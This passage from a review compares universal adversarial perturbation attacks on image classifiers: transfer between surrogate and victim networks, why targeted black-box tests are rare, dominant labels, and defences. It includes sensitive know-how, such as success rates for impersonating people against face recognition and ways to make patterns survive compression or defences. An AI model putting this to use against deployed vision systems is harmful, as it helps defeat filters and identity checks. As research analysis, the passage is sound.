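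Wu and colleagues argue that crafting the pattern on the victim model avoids the loss of strength that comes with transfer. They report better results than UAP and the singular-vector method, and they also tested the attack on Microsoft's Azure service. Their budget limits the Frobenius norm, which is the L2 norm of all the pattern's values together, so their fooling rates aren't directly comparable with results under an L-infinity budget of 10. An attacker can also use the first model as a surrogate and transfer a DUAttack pattern to a second model without querying the second.

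### Shared data, aligned pixels and visible patterns

The transfer tests favour the attacker because, as in most published transfer tests, the surrogates and victims were all trained on ImageNet. The data-dependent methods also take their crafting images from it. Data-free methods need no photographs, but they still need a surrogate trained on ImageNet. We expect a company's classifier, trained on its own photographs and classes, to share fewer weaknesses with the surrogate. A direct test would train two copies of one network on different image collections and compare how well a pattern transfers to each.

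The tests also add the pattern digitally, with each value in its intended place. In practice, a service may crop, shrink or compress an image before classifying it. For example, suppose a pattern has one-pixel-wide stripes that alternately add and subtract 10. If the service halves the image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, each pair becomes (10 − 10)/2 = 0, and the pattern disappears. Stripes eight pixels wide would keep their full strength. A small shift matters less because a convolutional network responds to a shifted texture in much the same way.

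Tests with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, give some evidence of this effect. Lee and colleagues compressed images that carried a PSP-UAP pattern crafted on ResNet-152. The average fooling rate on the other four networks fell from 77.7% to 65.4%, and the white-box rate fell from 85.7% to 58.6%. Much of the attack's effect therefore survives compression, but black-box rates measured on uncompressed images overstate how well the attack would work against a service that compresses them. PSP-UAP uses rotation and rescaling when crafting its patterns, so patterns from other methods may be more fragile.

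Defences reduce transfer much further. The same pattern from ResNet-152 had fooling rates of 19.8% and 13.1% on two networks defended by ensemble adversarial training. RHP did considerably better against such networks in the nine-defence comparison, but that test used a budget of 16 and a different measure of success.

The budget also has a large effect. Lee and colleagues report that PSP-UAP patterns crafted on DenseNet-121 fooled three other networks at average rates of 38.1% with a budget of 8, 51.3% with 10 and 76.3% with 16. Doubling the budget doubled the fooling rate, so a claim about transfer means little without the budget.

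Larger budgets make the pattern easier to see. Lee and colleagues note that universal perturbations can leave visible artefacts, particularly in large plain areas. An image-dependent attack could change a clear sky less and foliage or gravel more, while a universal perturbation has the same strength everywhere. This may not matter if an automatic upload filter never shows the image to a person, but a human moderator might notice the same texture on every picture. Fooling rates don't measure this risk, and an L-infinity budget limits it only indirectly.

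## Why targeted black-box tests are rare

The fooling rates in the previous section count any changed label as a success. A targeted black-box test is stricter. The attacker uses a surrogate model to craft a pattern for one class, such as "container ship", adds it to thousands of images, and counts only the images to which the victim model assigns that label. The papers that introduced UAP, GAP and RHP don't include this test, and it is still uncommon.

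### What the three papers tested

Sorting the experiments with fixed patterns by access and goal leaves one column empty:

| Method | White-box, untargeted | White-box, targeted | Black-box, untargeted | Black-box, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | Six classifiers | None | 30 pairs of surrogate and victim | None |
| GAP | Four classifiers and a segmentation network | Inception-v3, ten classes; a segmentation network, one label map | Six pairs, plus a pattern crafted on two surrogates | None |
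| RHP | None | None | Nine defended classifiers and an object detector | None |

Yang and colleagues, who work on targeted attacks, say that UAP, GAP and RHP all tend towards the untargeted black-box problem, but this fully describes only RHP. The RHP paper reports only untargeted black-box attacks and leaves targeted ones to future work. UAP is always untargeted, but it has as many white-box results as any method of its time. The description fits GAP least well. Poursaeed and colleagues call targeted universal perturbations the most challenging of their four settings and claim to be the first to make effective ones.

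Their transfer table covers only untargeted patterns, even though they already had targeted patterns, several trained networks and a working transfer test. To test targeted patterns too, they would have had to do little more than match the networks' image sizes and run the perturbed images through a second classifier.

### A definition that counts any change

Targeted tests are rare partly because the definition and algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced are both untargeted. A small change would make the algorithm targeted. The attacker could compute the gap and direction for the wanted class t alone, step towards that boundary, and repeat until t has the highest score. The steps would be longer. In the earlier DeepFool example, the two boundaries were 4 and 6 away, so an attacker who wanted the farther class would have to move the image 50% farther.

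The definition can therefore explain why the UAP paper has no targeted tests, but not why later papers lack targeted transfer tests. GAP (Poursaeed et al.) already had a targeted loss about a year after UAP appeared. An attacker could also train RHP's gradient transformer to lower the loss for a target class t instead of raising the loss for the true label.

RHP's striped pattern may be a bigger obstacle to targeted attacks than its loss. GAP's targeted patterns contain shapes that resemble the wanted class, whereas RHP's stripes can't form the outline of a finch or a soccer ball and could at best resemble a texture. Li and colleagues found that the layout of the regions affects which wrong labels the model predicts, so an attacker might be able to choose among a few texture-like classes by changing the layout, but probably not among all 1,000.

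### Beating one rival or all of them

Targeted transfer is also harder. With y for the true class and t for the chosen one, the two goals are:

untargeted: max_{c≠y} k_c(x + v) > k_y(x + v)

targeted: k_t(x + v) > max_{c≠t} k_c(x + v)

An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 999 wrong classes scores higher than the true class, while a targeted attack must make one particular class score higher than all the others.

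A small example with three classes shows how a pattern can achieve the first goal and miss the second. Suppose the surrogate and the victim give a clean image the same scores, but the pattern shifts those scores differently:

| | True class | Rival class | Chosen class | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, both models | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | True |
| Shift on the surrogate | −1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | |
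| Perturbed image, surrogate | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Chosen |
| Shift on the victim | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 | |
| Perturbed image, victim | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | Rival |

On the surrogate, the pattern succeeds as both an untargeted and a targeted attack. On the victim, the chosen class scores 2.3 and the true class 2.2, but the rival scores higher than both. The untargeted attack therefore succeeds because the label has changed, while the targeted attack fails because the new label is not the chosen class. For the chosen class to win, its score would have had to rise by more than 1.4.

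The targeted attack fails because the victim's scores move in a different direction from the surrogate's, not just by a smaller amount. If every shift on the victim were s times the shift on the surrogate, the chosen class would pass the rival at s = 1/3 and the true class at s = 1/2, while the rival would pass the true class only at s = 2/3. The label would then change first to the chosen class, so the targeted and untargeted attacks would succeed or fail together. In the table, the chosen class gains 0.8 on the victim, which corresponds to s = 0.4. At that strength the rival should gain 0.2, but it gains 0.9.

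In image-dependent attacks, the targeted success rate can be far lower on the victim than on the surrogate. Yang and colleagues crafted targeted perturbations on Inception-v3 for eight classes, with a budget of 16. MIM, the momentum attack from the RHP comparison, produced the chosen label for 99.9% of images on the surrogate, but for an average of 0.5% on six other ordinary networks. Logit, a later attack that takes 300 steps per image, reached 99.6% on the surrogate and an average of 3.2% on the other six.

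However, difficulty explains low success rates better than it explains missing tests. Even a 0.5% success rate would help readers judge how far the threat extends. Difficulty could explain the missing results only if researchers skipped the tests because they expected them to fail, or ran them and left out the numbers. The papers can't show whether either happened.

### Dominant labels

Untargeted universal perturbations often move images to certain wrong labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this with GoogLeNet. They drew a graph of the labels, with an arrow from class i to class j if the perturbation moved most images of class i to label j. The graph had separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to the same label. They called these labels dominant and suggested that the labels occupy large regions of the image space, which would make them easy to reach from most images.

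*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* describes a perturbation crafted to make VGG-16's scores for a perturbed image as different as possible from those for the clean image. The result was extreme: the perturbation changed 97.4% of the labels, and the network classified 90.1% of all images as "brain coral".

The share of images labelled brain coral does not seem to reflect the size of that class's region in image space. If it did, brain coral would fill far more of the space than the other 999 classes combined, and random noise should often produce that label too. Zhang and colleagues tried noise that changed 42.7% of the labels, and only 50 of 50,000 images became or stayed brain coral, which is about the number of brain coral photographs the set should contain.

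This refutes only a strong form of the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues had to assume that a region's size is the only factor and that the share of images is proportional to that size, and they acknowledge that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues never said so. A region could be small overall but lie close to most photographs in one particular direction, and random noise would almost never point that way.

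In another experiment, they crafted patterns using images from a single class, which lowered the fooling rate only slightly. Repeated runs with the same class mostly led to the same dominant label, while a different class led to a different one. The size of the network's regions doesn't change with the crafting images, so it can't be the main reason one label dominates.

Zhang and colleagues propose instead that the pattern's own scores overwhelm those of the image. They gave VGG-16 the pattern alone and compared its class scores with the average scores for perturbed images. The two sets matched almost exactly, and most of the pattern's highest-scoring classes were also among the most common wrong labels. Inside the network, the response to a perturbed image was closer to the response to the clean image in the first few layers, but closer to the response to the pattern in most later layers.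 This extends their earlier account of targeted patterns, in which the pattern is the signal and the image is the noise.

The account explains why the labels are concentrated, but not why the search leads to brain coral. Dominance also seems to be a by-product of the search rather than a good goal for it. When Zhang and colleagues optimised directly for similarity between the pattern's scores and the perturbed image's scores, the fooling rate fell from 97.4% to 94.6% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 80.2% on ResNet-152.

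Nor is one label always so dominant. In the comparison by Mopuri and colleagues, UAP's patterns spread VGG-F's predictions over many more classes.

The brain coral result is encouraging for targeted attacks because it shows that a fixed pattern can drive nearly all images to one label on the network it was crafted for. A targeted black-box attack must also produce a label the attacker chose, and do so on a different network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew their graph only for GoogLeNet, so it doesn't show whether the same labels dominate on other networks.

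The same images tend to resist different patterns. Two of Zhang and colleagues' patterns for VGG-16 left 1,282 and 1,307 of the 50,000 labels unchanged, and 1,028 images resisted both. By chance, the overlap would be about 34. Zhang and colleagues also found a high overlap between patterns crafted for different networks. The resistant images tended to have more edges and contrast, as in repetitive textures.

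### Choosing the label on the surrogate

In white-box tests, an attacker can choose the label fairly reliably. Poursaeed and colleagues crafted fixed patterns for ten randomly selected classes on Inception-v3, with an L-infinity budget of 10. The average targeted success rate on the ImageNet validation images was 52.0%, and it rose to 89.1% when the generator could adapt the perturbation to each image.

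The rate varies by class. Among the illustrated patterns, soccer ball reached 74.1%, knot 63.6%, teapot 62.2% and finch 61.8%. All four are above the average, so if they were among the ten random classes, the other six averaged about 43%. Adapting the pattern to each image raised the rate to 95.0% for knot and 90.6% for teapot. Fixed patterns therefore had rates roughly 30 points lower for these two classes, while GAP's untargeted results showed no consistent loss from using a fixed pattern.

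*Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2020 as a successor to GAP, reports an average of 66.57% over ten random classes at the same budget. It presents this as a clear improvement on GAP's 52.0%, but its results come from VGG and ResNet classifiers, while GAP's figure comes from Inception-v3, and each group drew its own ten classes. For soccer ball, a class in both papers, the rates are much closer, at 76.75% on VGG-16 and 74.1% on Inception-v3. Running both methods on one network with the same classes would show how much of the 15-point difference comes from the method.

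Hashemi and colleagues changed GAP's loss to improve transfer. They had compared the average feature maps of several networks using structural similarity, a measure on which 1 means that two images are identical. Between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the similarity was 0.57 after the first layer, 0.17 after the second and 0.01 after the fifth. A disturbance in the first layer should therefore carry over to other networks better than one in a deeper layer. With H_t for the cross-entropy of the chosen class and A₁ for the average feature map of the first layer, the generator minimises

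0.7 · H_t − 0.3 · log ‖A₁(x + v)‖₂.

The first term steers the image towards the chosen class, and the second makes the first layer respond more strongly. Hashemi and colleagues say they added the second term to help targeted patterns transfer, but they report transfer only for untargeted ones.

The term would probably do little to control which label the network predicts. The first layer mostly detects edges and colours, which all classes share. Making it respond more strongly can spoil the input to every later layer without favouring any class. TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP, the data-free methods described earlier, drop class labels from the loss altogether. Some of the progress in untargeted transfer thus comes from disturbing the early features that networks share, before they separate the classes, and a targeted attack can't rely on that alone.

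### Keeping the label on another network

Zhang and colleagues say in their survey that researchers rarely discuss targeted black-box attacks with universal perturbations. The main results available to them were their own, from perturbations crafted using photographs outside the victim model's training data. These perturbations had relatively low targeted success rates on most other networks, but higher rates on networks from the same architecture family.

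Yang and colleagues later published figures for this method beside their own. They used an L-infinity budget of 10, the class "sea lion", and crafting images from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs for object detection. Their own attack, C-GSP, is a universal function, and they trained it for this one class:

| Surrogate → victim | Fixed pattern: any label change | Fixed pattern: sea lion | C-GSP: any label change | C-GSP: sea lion |
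|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 → VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| VGG-19 → VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% | 88.2% | 49.0% |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-152 | 36.0% | 0.01% | 35.2% | 0.14% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% | 83.9% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-152 → VGG-19 | 55.1% | 1.1% | 83.2% | 24.8% |

On their own surrogates, the fixed patterns had targeted success rates of 82.9% for VGG-16, 75.6% for VGG-19 and 70.2% for ResNet-152. The VGG-19 pattern's success rate on VGG-16 was more than half its rate on VGG-19. On ResNet-152, the VGG-16 pattern changed more than a third of the labels, but almost none of them to the target class, sea lion.

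The 0.01% labelled as sea lions is about five of the 50,000 images. The validation set should contain about 50 photographs of sea lions, so unless the count leaves those out, ResNet-152 recognised fewer sea lions with the pattern than it would have without it. If the changed labels had been spread evenly over 999 classes, each class would have received 0.036% of the images. The pattern therefore changed ResNet-152's labels without steering them towards the target class.

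These results are also relevant to whether dominant labels persist across networks. A targeted pattern makes its chosen class dominate on the surrogate, much as the untargeted pattern for VGG-16 made brain coral dominate. In the table, this dominance partly carries over between the two VGG networks but not between VGG and ResNet. Untargeted patterns may behave differently, and the results cover only one class. Researchers could settle the question with little extra work by recording which labels the victim networks give in ordinary transfer tests, as well as how many labels change.

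A fooling rate can hide this failure. The survey's transfer table lists untargeted rates for the data-free patterns of 83.4% from VGG-19 to VGG-16 and 35.4% from VGG-19 to ResNet-152. Yang and colleagues list the same two rates for the sea lion pattern, so the survey apparently reports the untargeted measure for a targeted pattern. The ResNet-152 result was a failure for an attacker who wanted images classified as sea lions.

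The 2025 attack from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* improved on previous attacks but still rarely made a defended model output the chosen label.

### Universal functions keep the label better

From ResNet-152 to the VGG networks, C-GSP's function changes more labels than the fixed pattern does, and about a third of the changed labels become sea lion, compared with 2 to 3% for the fixed pattern. But from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the function reaches only 0.14%.

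With a budget of 16 and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, functions reach much higher rates. Yang and colleagues compared C-GSP with CD-AP, an earlier generator by Naseer and colleagues that also adapts its perturbation to each image. The rates are averages over eight chosen classes:

| Attack | Type | Six ordinary victims | Three ensemble-trained victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | Image-dependent | 0.5% | 0.1% or less |
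| Logit | Image-dependent | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| CD-AP | Universal function, one generator per class | 45.1% | 1.6% |
| C-GSP | Universal function, one generator for all eight classes | 51.1% | 36.4% |

The six ordinary victim models include VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Yang and colleagues think image-dependent attacks fail because they overfit to one image and one model. A generator has to find a perturbation that works on many images, which favours features of the target class. Their test with stretched perturbations, described earlier, also supports this on unseen networks. Given the generator's perturbations without any photograph, the networks had an average confidence in the target class of 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. With MIM's perturbations, it was below 0.01. Networks trained on the same data can therefore share enough of a class's features for a faint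 perturbation developed on one network to make another predict that class.

The ensemble-trained victims are the same three kinds of model that Li and colleagues attacked with RHP, so targeted attacks on such defences can succeed. C-GSP does better on them largely because it blurs the perturbation slightly during training, so the generator learns features that survive the blur. Blurring CD-AP's perturbations only after training raised its success rate on the defended models to 5.1% but lowered it on ordinary ones. As with RHP, coarser perturbations worked better against these defences.

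A harder test assigned each image a random target class out of all 1,000. C-GSP averaged a 29.1% success rate over six ordinary victim models, ranging from 22.9% on GoogLeNet to 37.4% on Inception-ResNet-v2. The best image-dependent attack averaged 2.5%.

For this test, Yang and colleagues trained 20 generators with 50 classes each, because a single generator became less effective as the number of classes grew. They also put similar classes in different sets, because generators trained and transferred less well when their classes were similar. To do this, they used the weights for each class in a classifier's last layer as that class's coordinates, then used a sampling method to pick sets of classes whose coordinates were far apart.

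The 29.1% result shows that targeted transfer from a single surrogate is feasible, but it is little evidence about UAP, GAP's fixed patterns or RHP, because C-GSP computes each perturbation from the image it will be added to, and the budget was 16, not 10. In another test with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP's rate on ResNet-152 fell from 49.6% with a budget of 16 to 31.0% with 12 and 16.3% with 8.

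### A new pattern for every class

Computing time may also explain why these tests are rare. An untargeted attack needs one pattern for each surrogate, while a full targeted test on ImageNet needs 1,000. In the 2025 comparison, direct optimisation took 28 minutes to produce one VGG-16 pattern, so 1,000 patterns would take more than 19 days. Yang and colleagues left all earlier instance-agnostic attacks out of their 1,000-class comparison because each would have needed 1,000 trained models.

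The computation required is a good reason to avoid testing all 1,000 classes, but it is a poor reason to skip targeted tests entirely, because a useful test doesn't need every class. Poursaeed and colleagues used ten, and Yang and colleagues used eight in their main comparison. Crafting patterns has also become faster. Zhang and colleagues report that their method with the similarity loss needs about one minute per pattern on a single graphics card, so 1,000 patterns of that kind would take about 17 hours. Once the patterns exist, testing them on another network requires no further optimisation.

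A more basic limit, noted in the survey, is that a fixed pattern can aim at only one class for all images. An attacker who wants dogs labelled as cats and cars labelled as boats needs another method. One extension, the Double Targeted Attack, uses a single pattern to send images of one selected class to a chosen label. A universal function such as C-GSP can take the target class as an input.

### When any error will do

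Many attackers may not need the classifier to output a particular label. Almost any mistake helps someone who wants to make an image search useless or keep a camera from recognising objects. Almost any mistake is also useful to a researcher testing whether a classifier is stable under small changes.

Targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent when a classifier has only two outputs. If a filter labels every image "allowed" or "blocked", any attack that changes a blocked image's label makes it "allowed". With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, causing a specific error is much harder than causing any error, so ImageNet results may understate what an attacker could do to a two-output filter. Disrupting a vision-language model's answer is probably also easier than dictating it, because any wrong answer will do.

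Some attackers need a specific answer. To impersonate someone, for example, an attacker has to make a face recognition system match one particular identity. Yang and colleagues tested this by perturbing 1,000 face photographs to match one other person, with ArcFace as the surrogate and a budget of 16. C-GSP succeeded on 52.2% to 83.5% of pairs across four unseen face recognition models, compared with 21.2% to 44.3% for DIM, an image-dependent attack. Targeted transfer is therefore a practical concern for at least one widely used kind of system, although this result again comes from a universal function.

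Targeted tests are also informative to researchers who only study disruption. Zhang and colleagues found that plain stripes and checkerboards, drawn without optimisation, attack unseen networks better than an earlier method that optimises its perturbations. A high fooling rate may therefore reflect only a general sensitivity to structured noise, as with the random stripes in the RHP ablation. A checkerboard might make a network classify a few more images as quilts, but it should hardly ever make it classify them as finches. If a pattern crafted on one network for the class "finch" makes an unseen network classify 30% of images as finches, the two networks must share something specific about that class.

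Yang and colleagues give another reason to run targeted black-box tests: inefficient attacks can make models look more robust than they are. In the 1,000-class test, C-GSP reached a success rate of 29.1%, while the image-dependent attacks averaged 2.5% at best on the same victim models. The image-dependent results alone might have suggested that the models were nearly safe from targeted attacks.

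### Baselines that papers inherit

A new attack has to beat earlier ones, and the easiest way to compare them is to repeat the published setting. Yang and colleagues study targeted attacks, but they compared their work with UAP, GAP and RHP only in that setting, which measures untargeted error-rate increases against ensemble-trained models. Of the 42 figures for these methods in their table, 41 are identical to those published by Li and colleagues. The exception, for UAP with a budget of 32, repeats the value for a different victim model. They almost certainly copied the figures instead of rerunning the attacks.

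Copying results from earlier papers saves work but also spreads mistakes. Hashemi and colleagues list GAP's untargeted fooling rate of 82.7% under ResNet-152, although Poursaeed and colleagues measured it on Inception-v3. Their 82.16% average for GAP includes this misplaced figure.

Reusing baselines from earlier papers can keep a convention going, but it can't explain how the convention began. It also doesn't prevent targeted tests. Hashemi and colleagues compared their targeted white-box result with GAP's 52.0% because that number was available. The original papers on UAP, GAP and RHP report no results for targeted transfer, so anyone who wants that comparison has to craft new patterns for every baseline, and must first modify the method for UAP and RHP.
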